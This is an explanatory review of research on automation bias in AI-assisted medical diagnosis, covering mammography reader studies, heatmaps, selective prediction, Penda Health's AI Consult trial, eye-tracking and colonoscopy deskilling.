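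Other experiments with non-clinicians had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which participants performed slightly better when they made a prediction before seeing the AI's, and another, also led by Fogliato, that detected no effect of order. Their own study tested forcing with clinicians and reproduced both the lower agreement with the AI and the lower ratings, but it did not show that the clinicians had become better at recognising the AI's mistakes. Pesapane and colleagues found that radiologists followed wrong advice at nearly the same rate in either order.

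*The Devil's Advocate*, which reports an experiment with 30 experienced physiatrists (rehabilitation doctors), suggests why forcing may work differently with experts. When AI advice arrives after they have made a decision, they compare the two, so any contradiction is more noticeable. Senior doctors may feel that this threatens their professional identity, because their reputation rests on deciding independently. A crowdworker answering questions for a small payment has much less to lose by changing an answer.

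### What a clinician-first rule protects and costs

Under a clinician-first rule, clinicians record their opinion before seeing the AI's output, so the AI cannot direct their first search or suggest their first diagnosis. The hospital can use this record to measure reliance on the AI. The record may also matter in court, since jurors can take a different view of a radiologist who read the images twice. But the rule cannot guarantee a careful first reading, because a radiologist can comply by glancing at the images and recording "normal" just to reveal the AI's marks.

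The drawbacks of having the clinician read first vary with the task. CAD as a second reader took longer than concurrent CAD, while the veterinary study found no clear difference in time. Clinicians may also like the tool less and stop using it, or click through the first step without thinking. The harm to patients comes from clinicians rejecting correct advice.

This drawback can be large because a clinician-first rule may make people less willing to follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose that clinicians and an AI disagree on 100 cases, and the clinicians cannot tell when the AI is right. They settle on the AI's answer in 30 of these cases if they see it from the start, but in only 5 if they record their own answer first.

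| | AI right in 67 of 100 disagreements | AI right in 33 of 100 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians take the AI's answer in 30 cases | About 20 errors corrected, 10 introduced | About 10 errors corrected, 20 introduced |
| Clinicians take the AI's answer in 5 cases | About 3 errors corrected, 2 introduced | About 2 errors corrected, 3 introduced |

If all errors are equally serious, the clinician-first rule helps when the AI is wrong in more than half of the disagreements. When the AI is right in most of them, the rule prevents more corrections than mistakes and replaces over-reliance with under-reliance. The veterinary radiologists seem to have relied on the AI too little, since they kept nearly all of their first answers while the AI was probably right in most disagreements. In cancer screening, however, a missed tumour can do far more harm than an unnecessary recall, so a hospital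 might want its radiologists to accept the AI's flags more readily than its negative results.

A hospital could keep the unaided first reading and still reduce this drawback by changing how clinicians handle disagreements with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking for a written reason when a radiologist rejects confident AI advice on a critical finding, or bringing in a second radiologist. The hospital could also send disagreements to an arbiter, as the GEMINI study did. An arbiter who had not already read the mammogram would have no first decision to defend, although she might still anchor on the readers' decision to clear the woman.

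## What the screen shows

Software that reads mammograms typically calculates a score for each suspicious spot. Suppose it gives a faint shadow a 12% chance of being cancer. The developer could display "12%" beside the image, convert the score to a BI-RADS grade, draw a box around the shadow, or show nothing because 12% is below the threshold for a mark. The radiologist may reach a different decision depending on the display, even though the AI's analysis is the same.

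| What the screen shows | What a clinician can infer | How the inference fails when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A mark | The score passed a threshold that someone chose | She may dismiss a cancer that scored just below it |
| A category | Which decision the AI's output supports | She cannot see whether it was a close call |
| A probability | How strongly the AI's output points to disease | The number may not suit her patients |
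| A heatmap or box | Which part of the image influenced the output | She may accept a wrong diagnosis because the place looks right, or neglect the rest of the image |
| A written explanation | Reasons that she can check against the case | Fluent wording may make a weak conclusion look sound |
| An alert colour | How serious the AI rates the problem | Green may reassure her about an error the AI missed |
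| Nothing | The AI found nothing, withheld its answer or never ran | She may treat all of these as a sign of health |

### Where to set the threshold

Brancato, Magni and Saieva simulated an AI second reader that flagged mammograms with a cancer probability of at least 10%. A lower threshold would catch more cancers and flag more healthy women. It would also change what a clinician can infer from a flag or the lack of one. The following example illustrates this for an invented service where 0.5% of women have cancer.

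| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked | 80% | 90% |
| Healthy women marked | 5% | 15% |
| Chance of cancer if marked | 1 in 13 | 1 in 34 |
| Chance of cancer if unmarked | 1 in 950 | 1 in 1,700 |

With the lower threshold, each mark is less worrying and each unmarked mammogram is more reassuring. Radiologists may then search unmarked mammograms less carefully. The AI would miss fewer cancers, but the radiologists might find fewer of those it missed.

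When AI fails to mark a cancer, readers can become much more likely to miss it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes a reader study of 60 mammograms that included 14 AI false negatives and 14 false positives. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no prompt, which is a fall from about 10 of 14 cancers found to five or six. The difficulty of these cancers can't explain the fall, because both percentages are for the same kind of case.

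*Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on this work, recommends calibrating thresholds for AI-assisted reading. A threshold that suits the software when it works alone may be too high when a person relies on its marks. But a very low threshold would produce so many false marks that radiologists might start ignoring them.

### A category or a probability

Radiologists can easily copy a BI-RADS grade into a report, whether it is right or wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with grades from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 grades were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.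 For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

A grade also doesn't show how close the AI came to choosing a different one. A lesion that barely qualifies for grade 4 looks the same on the screen as one that nearly qualifies for grade 5. In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output to reduce automation bias. A radiologist might then question a grade with a probability of 55% more readily than one with a probability of 95%.

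But clinicians can also follow wrong numbers. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave hospital clinicians AI scores from 0 ("unlikely") to 100 ("likely") for three possible causes of a patient's breathing failure. Where the AI was mostly wrong, the clinicians made the right treatment decision 50% of the time with the scores, compared with 62% without AI.

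A probability also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose the software reports a 60% chance of pneumonia in a hospital where 30% of patients have it. In a clinic where only 5% have it, the same evidence would justify a probability of about 16%. If nobody adjusts the software for the clinic, the clinic's doctors will see a probability that is far too high. Jabbour and colleagues adjusted their scores for how common each disease was, so that 50 always marked the line between a negative and a positive prediction.

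### Six radiologists with and without heatmaps

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output. In principle, a radiologist could use it to catch mistakes, such as the AI grading a breast as suspicious because of a harmless scar. In the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, adding heatmaps made no significant difference to radiologists' errors.

The best result for heatmaps comes from *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, *European Radiology*, 2026). Six breast radiologists at a cancer centre in Milan, two each with little, moderate and extensive experience, read 200 mammograms without AI, with an AI's BI-RADS-like grade, and with the grade and a heatmap. Half of the mammograms showed cancer. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category,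 making them wrong but still plausible.

The radiologists saw the AI's grade before deciding in some cases and after an initial reading in others. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports how many shifted grades they followed.

| | Grade only | Grade and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| AI second | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

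Both the AI-first and the AI-second errors are better described as automation bias. The researchers use that term for the AI-first errors but call the AI-second errors "anchoring-related revision bias", because the radiologist gave up a correct first impression for the AI's wrong grade, which is the opposite of anchoring on it.

The two rates are also not quite comparable. The 180 AI-second cases seem to include some in which the radiologist's first impression was already wrong, so there was no correct answer to give up. On mammograms with unaltered grades, the radiologists' unaided accuracy was 86.2%. If their first impressions were right about as often in the AI-second cases, they gave up roughly 39% of their correct answers. Similarly, the radiologists may have made some of the 65 AI-first errors even without the AI.

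The heatmap session came last, at least a month after the session with grades alone. By then, the radiologists had seen each mammogram twice and used the AI once, so they may have become more familiar with the cases or more wary of implausible grades. Practice could therefore explain part of the fall. To separate it from the effect of the heatmaps, the researchers could have given half the radiologists the heatmap session before the session with grades alone.

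The heatmaps may also have given radiologists a clue that a grade was wrong. The researchers changed the AI's grades, but AuntMinnieEurope does not mention any change to the heatmaps. If the heatmaps still reflected the AI's original analysis, a radiologist might have seen a bright spot next to a grade that was too low. When a real AI makes a mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis as its grade, so the two may agree.

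After statistical adjustment, the odds of following a wrong AI grade were 44% lower with heatmaps than without them when the AI came first (odds ratio 0.56, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71) and 39% lower when it came second (0.61, 0.48 to 0.78). The unadjusted odds ratios are lower, at about 0.38 and 0.41, so the adjusted benefit is smaller than the halved rates suggest.

The least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of wrong grades (25 of 60 readings) when they saw the grade first, and the most experienced followed 30.0% (18 of 60). Each group had two radiologists, so one unusual reader could account for the difference. With heatmaps, the least experienced pair's rate fell to 20.0%, but the most experienced pair still made a biased decision in about one in six cases.

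The researchers present the study as evidence that automation bias exists and that design can change it. They do not claim to have measured how often the bias occurs in screening, where cancer is much rarer and a deployed AI would make far fewer errors.

### Explanations that did not help

In two larger experiments, explanations gave much less protection. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes the first, which Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. Clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states used written case descriptions and chest X-rays to diagnose patients who had breathing failure. Some saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, whose errors followed a pattern.

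Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes the second study, by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues. They showed 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice came with either a local explanation, which was a box around the suspicious area, or a global explanation, which showed similar X-rays from earlier patients.

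| Diagnostic accuracy | Standard or correct AI | Biased or incorrect AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour: prediction only | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Jabbour: prediction and explanation | 77.4% | 63.9% |
| Prinster: similar X-rays | 85.3% | 26.1% |
| Prinster: box on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |

The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment were 73% accurate without AI. The biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations reduced that loss by only 2.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations could help only clinicians who recognised from them that the AI was relying on something misleading. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that patients' demographics could systematically bias an AI.

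In the study by Prinster and colleagues, clinicians were 7.5 points more accurate with boxes than with similar X-rays when the AI was right, and 2.5 points less accurate when it was wrong. If all errors count equally and both differences are real, boxes are better whenever the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. But the study compared the two kinds of explanation only with each other, so it cannot show whether either is better than no explanation.

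Physicians also decided faster with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers measured "simple trust" by how quickly physicians agreed or disagreed with the AI, so the term describes behaviour, not attitude. A box can save time by directing a physician straight to a pneumonia, but when the AI's diagnosis is wrong, deciding faster leaves less time to notice the mistake.

These results are compatible with the Milan results. An explanation can help a clinician reject bad advice if it visibly conflicts with that advice, as the Milan heatmaps may have done. A box around an abnormal area gives her little reason to doubt the AI if the AI has found the right place but named the wrong disease.

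Experiments that use only correct advice, such as the follow-up study by Gaube and colleagues, cannot detect this problem. In that study, annotations on the X-ray significantly improved accuracy among internal and emergency physicians but made little difference to radiologists, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports.

Written explanations carry a similar risk. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that language models may increase automation bias because their fluent, confident wording can convey more certainty than their output warrants. The review reports that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

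### Twelve radiographers who kept their answers

Explanations can also make clinicians wary of an AI whose diagnoses they mostly agree with. *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) studied 12 British radiographers with extra training in writing diagnostic reports. Each examined 18 sets of X-rays of the arm, hand or shoulder. For each set, they recorded their own opinion, saw the AI's heatmap, and then saw its classification of the case as normal or abnormal.

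The radiographers' majority opinion matched the AI's diagnosis in 26 of 30 cases. But when they saw an abnormality, they often disagreed with the heatmap about where it was. Of 144 such judgements, 32 showed full agreement, 46 partial agreement and 66 none. The radiographers' trust ratings followed their agreement with the heatmap more closely than their agreement with the diagnosis.

This trust had almost no connection with whether the radiographers would change their minds. In 216 decisions, they said they would switch in two and might switch in another 35. They had little reason to switch when the AI agreed with them, but they fully disagreed with its diagnosis 23 times. Even if both definite switches came from those 23 cases, they would have switched in less than 9% of them.

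The radiographers held firmly to their first opinions. That might be under-reliance, but the study can't establish whether they were right to, because the researchers had no independent diagnoses for the X-rays and used the radiographers' majority opinion as the truth. They also asked the radiographers what they would do, and didn't record a revised diagnosis.

### When the AI withholds its answer

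One way to reduce clinicians' reliance on wrong predictions is to hide the ones most likely to be wrong. In selective prediction, the AI shows an output only when its estimated reliability is high enough, and otherwise leaves the decision to the clinician. According to Healthcare in Europe (2025), mammography researchers are developing ways to predict when an AI is uncertain so that radiologists see its support only when it is likely to help.

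Simulations of selective prediction usually assume that when the AI withholds an answer, clinicians will decide as they would without it. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with breathing failure. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could need any combination of these treatments or none.

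Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see some predictions replaced by the message "the model defers to you". A clinician in the second group might see scores for heart failure and COPD but not for pneumonia.

The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld all the wrong ones and a few right ones, which made up about 11% of the total. A real system would have to estimate which predictions were wrong and would probably do worse. The table covers only the treatment decisions for which the AI's prediction was on the list to be withheld.

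| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions reduced unneeded treatments to about the level without AI. But clinicians missed needed treatments as often as when they saw the mostly wrong predictions, which was 11 more in every 100 than without AI. The researchers note that in breathing failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

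The overall benefit is less certain. Accuracy was five points higher when predictions were withheld than when they were shown, but the researchers tested each group only against decisions made without AI. All participants also made their decisions without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison with their AI-assisted decisions.

Clinicians may have read a missing score as a sign that the patient did not have the disease. The researchers had tried to prevent this by making clinicians confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Alternatively, the scores may have brought those diseases to mind more easily than the one without a score.

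The increase in missed treatments was 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software in their practice and only 2 points among those who had. Experienced users may have understood the message better, but they were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare these groups.

In screening, a withheld answer can be a reason to look harder. Suppose an AI withholds its answer whenever it puts the chance of cancer between 5% and 30%, in a population where 0.5% of women have cancer. If its probabilities are accurate, every woman without an answer has at least 10 times the average risk, so a radiologist would be mistaken to read the blank space as a sign that nothing is wrong.

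### A safety net in Nairobi

An AI can also check each decision in the background and interrupt only when it detects a possible error. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses such a tool, called AI Consult. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent home an infant with a suspicious heart sound if the tool had not double-checked her work. A specialist later confirmed that the infant had a heart defect.

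*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed the tool, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI. The first version gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

The second version checks the patient's record whenever the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

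- Green appears as a checkmark and means that the model found no concerns.
- Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician can still reject the advice after a red alert. She records her own decision before the model checks it, so the tool acts as a second reader at each step.

The green checkmark also confirms that the tool is running, whereas an empty screen could mean either that the model found no error or that the connection failed. But the checkmark cannot confirm that the model found every error.

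Penda also had to decide when to show the alerts. It first considered checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found changing it awkward. Checking too early produced advice about unfinished notes. In one early version, acknowledging a red alert triggered a new check while the clinician was still writing, which could produce another red alert.

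The language model assigned the colour without a numerical threshold that Penda could adjust, so Penda changed the model's instructions and examples instead. It made missing vital signs, such as temperature, a reason for a red alert. It also relaxed the criteria for missing details in the patient's history, because these had triggered too many alerts and clinicians would have had to change their note-taking drastically to avoid them.

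Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits where clinicians had the tool. For diagnosis, that is about one fewer visit with an error in every 18. But the physicians judged care from the notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes could improve the records more than the care.

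The share of visits in which the tool's first response included a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. The researchers believe clinicians learned to avoid the errors that caused alerts. Clinicians may also have learned which details to type to keep the screen green. Red alerts, which stop the clinician, were still common at the end of the study.

### What the randomised trial found

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a 2025 randomised trial of the same tool. Across 16 Penda clinics, the researchers assigned 52 clinical officers to use it and 51 to work without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

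After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result partly because the groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and only 9% of the others. The trial therefore does not demonstrate a benefit from AI, though a modest one remains possible.

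The notes were better with AI. When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds that they considered the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high in the AI group. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents such results as better decisions. But the researchers also measured prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs, which did not clearly improve.

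The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and what the clinicians did about them.

| Quality of the advice | Alerts | Clinician's response | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | Followed it fully | 195 |
| Neutral | 40 | Followed it partly | 573 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | Did not follow it | 232 |

The clinicians rejected 23% of the red alerts outright, while arbiters in the Aberdeen screening study overruled 96% of AI flags. The difference is unsurprising, since most of Penda's red alerts were appropriate and most flags in breast screening concern healthy women.

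The experts considered the clinicians' response justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in at most 232 of the other 716, so they followed it partly or fully in at least 484 of them. Since the advice was usually good, the most likely explanation is that clinicians often followed too little of it. A compulsory pop-up can't ensure that clinicians carry out the whole recommendation, even if it makes them read the alert.

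Errors that the AI missed produced no red alert, so the review of red alerts cannot show how clinicians responded to them. Clinicians may have checked less for problems the tool did not point out. Clinicians with AI identified 50% of eligible patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% without it. The difference was statistically significant but could still be due to chance, since the researchers compared many outcomes.

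## How attention changes when an AI also searches

A clinician can read every alert and mark on the screen and still miss a disease because she has stopped looking elsewhere. Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before hospitals used AI, and much of the theory comes from that work.

### Why people check less

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain complacency as a shift of attention. An operator with several tasks can't watch all of them closely. If a machine has been doing one of them without trouble, she moves her attention to the others. Each hour without a problem seems to confirm her choice, so she checks the machine even less. Complacency is therefore greatest when the automation is reliable and the operator is busy. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as novices.

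In a single mammogram, areas that software has searched and left unmarked may similarly seem to need less of the radiologist's attention. Research cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) suggests that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, and that it depends on how complex it is to verify the advice.

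People can also look straight at something and not notice it. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists, working without AI, searched chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it. The article suggests that AI could help by marking every anomaly, but software that marks only nodules might narrow a radiologist's attention further.

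Checking less can be a reasonable response to a good AI. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year, 0.5% of them show cancer, and the AI marks 80% of the cancers. Only five of the 25 cancers will be unmarked. If she misses two of those five, she may find out years later or not at all, so she has little chance to learn from experience that she is checking too little.

### Better routine work, worse failures

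Automation can take over gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying the action out. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. Even the sceptics Jamieson and Skraaning call its selection criteria reasonable. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and with worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34).

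The trade-off was steeper in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The correlations in those experiments were 0.68 and −0.90, though the second figure comes from very few experiments. This is likely because people who still choose the action themselves keep track of the situation and can take over more easily.

This suggests that second reading should be among the safer roles when the AI fails, because the clinician has already searched the images and reached a decision. A concurrent reader that only marks suspicious spots affects the clinician's search but leaves the decision to her. One that also suggests a BI-RADS grade comes closer to choosing the action.

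Replacement should save the most work but also do the most damage when the AI fails, because no second person has looked at the images. In theory, it is less clear how the remaining human reader will behave. If she never sees the AI's output, its marks can't direct her attention. She might take less care because she knows the AI is also reading the images, or more care because no other person is.

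Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and the automation usually failed in a way that forced them to take over. When an AI misses a cancer, it keeps running and its screen looks the same as it does for a healthy woman, so its failures could be harder to notice than those in the experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that data from such experiments can predict performance in a complex workplace.

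### Why rare cancers are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. They may stop searching sooner, and they may want stronger evidence before reporting a target.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an American hospital. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

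Cancer is even rarer among the mammograms an AI leaves unmarked than among mammograms overall. In an earlier example, 1 in 200 women had cancer, but only 1 in 950 of those whose mammograms the AI had not marked did. A radiologist who searches unmarked mammograms less carefully may therefore be responding to this rarity as well as trusting the software.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites experiments in which computer-aided detection (CAD) reduced the effect when it was accurate but increased missed cancers when it was not. In other experiments the paper cites, over-reliance also depended on what people heard about CAD and how the screen presented it.

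### The Nottingham eye-tracking study

Taib, Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham also recorded where readers looked in the 60-mammogram study mentioned earlier, in which readers missed more cancers when the AI had failed to mark them. They published the results in *Radiology* in July 2026, and *Automation bias in action* is their abstract of the work. The 10 readers worked in the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial product from Lunit that marked every region scoring at least 10 out of 100.

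The AI had correctly marked 26 of the cancers and missed 14. It had also marked 14 healthy women and left six unmarked.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity, cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Median specificity, healthy women the AI marked | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second, cancers the AI missed | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Length of a fixation, healthy women the AI marked | 0.56 seconds | 0.54 seconds |

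A fixation is a pause of the eyes on one spot. All four differences were statistically significant, although the difference in fixations per second was only modestly so (p = 0.03). Fixations did not change when the AI's suggestions were correct, according to the researchers' comments in Hall's report.

The readers became better at clearing healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked. AuntMinnie shows one such mammogram, on which the AI made three marks, scored 10 to 35. Six of the 10 readers flagged the woman for recall without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them, or they may have dropped suspicions about unmarked areas.

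The changes in sensitivity and specificity both mean that readers recalled fewer women with AI. All of them read without AI first and with AI six weeks later, so they may have become less inclined to recall anyone in the meantime. Half of them would have had to start with AI to rule this out. But a general drop in recalls would not easily explain why fixations changed only when the AI was wrong.

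### Are the changes in gaze large enough?

The drop from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second is about 6%, or less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. If sensitivity had fallen in proportion to the number of fixations, it would have dropped from 71% to about 67%, but the researchers measured 39%.

The lost fixations could have mattered more if most would have landed on the cancer, which an average for the whole mammogram can't show. The readers may also have looked at the cancer for nearly as long as before but dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it. Eye-tracking researchers therefore separate search errors, where the reader never looks at the lesion, from recognition errors, where she looks too briefly, and decision errors, where she looks long enough but judges it harmless.

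Taib and colleagues think that readers searched less and paused less often when the AI failed to highlight the right area. Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism", which seems too strong. The small change in gaze fits the theory of complacency, but most of the lost sensitivity probably came from where readers looked or how they judged what they saw.

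Search errors need a different remedy from errors of judgement. A hospital could respond to search errors by making radiologists view every part of the image, but this would do little for a radiologist who had already seen the tumour and dismissed it.

The study also provides little evidence about ordinary screening, where most women are healthy and their mammograms have no mark. Only six of the 60 mammograms were of this kind, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The readers had little experience with AI, so they had not seen months of correct output that could have made them complacent.

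### Other eye-tracking studies

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the gaze of 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The radiologists' gaze changed more, but their accuracy improved.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast that fixations covered | 11.1% | 9.5% |
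| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |

The changes in coverage and time on the lesion were statistically significant, but the changes in reading time, sensitivity and specificity were not, although sensitivity came close (p = 0.06). A broader measure of accuracy, the chance that a reader rates a random woman with cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy one, rose from 0.93 to 0.97.

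The researchers describe this as a more efficient search. The theory of complacency predicts the same shift in gaze, from areas the AI seems to have covered to areas it has marked. Whether this helps depends on whether the AI is right. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says low AI scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. That saves time on healthy women but could harm a woman whose cancer has a low score.

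A pilot study, *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), suggests that radiologists react very differently to computer marks on chest X-rays. Three radiologists read X-rays with and without simulated marks. All three did better with the marks when these were correct. On 12 X-rays where the marks missed the abnormality, one radiologist's correct answers fell from eight without the marks to two with them, while the other two radiologists did slightly better with them.

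The radiologist who did so much worse also moved their eyes far less than the other two, with or without marks. Someone who searches little may depend more on the software, but one person's results can't establish this. The main analysis in the published version, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, covered only correctly marked X-rays, so the gaze data do not show how this radiologist searched the ones the software had missed.

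In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), radiologists' eye movements changed abruptly when they switched from free-text to structured reports, but their diagnostic accuracy stayed the same. A narrower search therefore doesn't prove that a radiologist missed disease.

### How far expertise protects

Experience gave only partial protection in Dratsch and colleagues' (2023) experiment with wrong BI-RADS grades. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the share of mammograms each group graded correctly.

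| Experience | AI grade right | AI grade wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The groups did about equally well when the AI was right, so experience made a clear difference only when it was wrong. Even then, the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these figures to practice, because the readers were responding to a simulated product with a high error rate. The study also compared different mammograms rather than the same ones with and without AI, so some of the difference could reflect how hard they were to grade.

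Later studies mostly agree that experience helps. More experienced readers followed fewer of the AI's wrong grades in the Milan study by Pesapane and colleagues, and relied less on the AI in the pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a stronger protective effect of experience. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, in 20 scans with and without AI. Readers at each level of experience gave 30 ratings of scans with false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 19 times without AI and seven times with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among the very experienced.

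That study tested false marks, which an expert can check by looking at the marked spot, but there is nothing to check when the AI fails to mark a cancer. The Nottingham readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, handled false marks better with AI than without, yet they missed far more of the cancers that the AI had missed. Experience may therefore protect better against false marks than against missing ones.

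Older research also suggests that CAD can hurt skilled readers more than others. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Povyakalo and colleagues in which CAD raised sensitivity 1.6 percentage points among the readers worst at telling cancers from healthy cases, but lowered it 14.5 points among the six best. A hospital that tracked only average sensitivity could miss such a loss among its best readers.

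### The Polish colonoscopy study

Clinicians who have used an AI for a long time might also perform worse when they work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Four Polish centres began using AI that marks such growths on the video, but their doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

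The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, so the study can't show whether beginners would fare better or worse.

The decline might have had other causes, because the researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI. They adjusted for some patient characteristics, but the patients may have differed in others. The centres also became busier. Total colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas.

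The doctors' results with AI strengthen this objection. They found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with it, also below the earlier 28.4%. Since such software usually increases detection, something else may have lowered the rate in the later period.

Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have become used to the AI's marks and searched less actively without them. Researchers could test this by switching the AI off for several weeks. If detection recovered quickly, the doctors had probably changed their habits without losing the skill.

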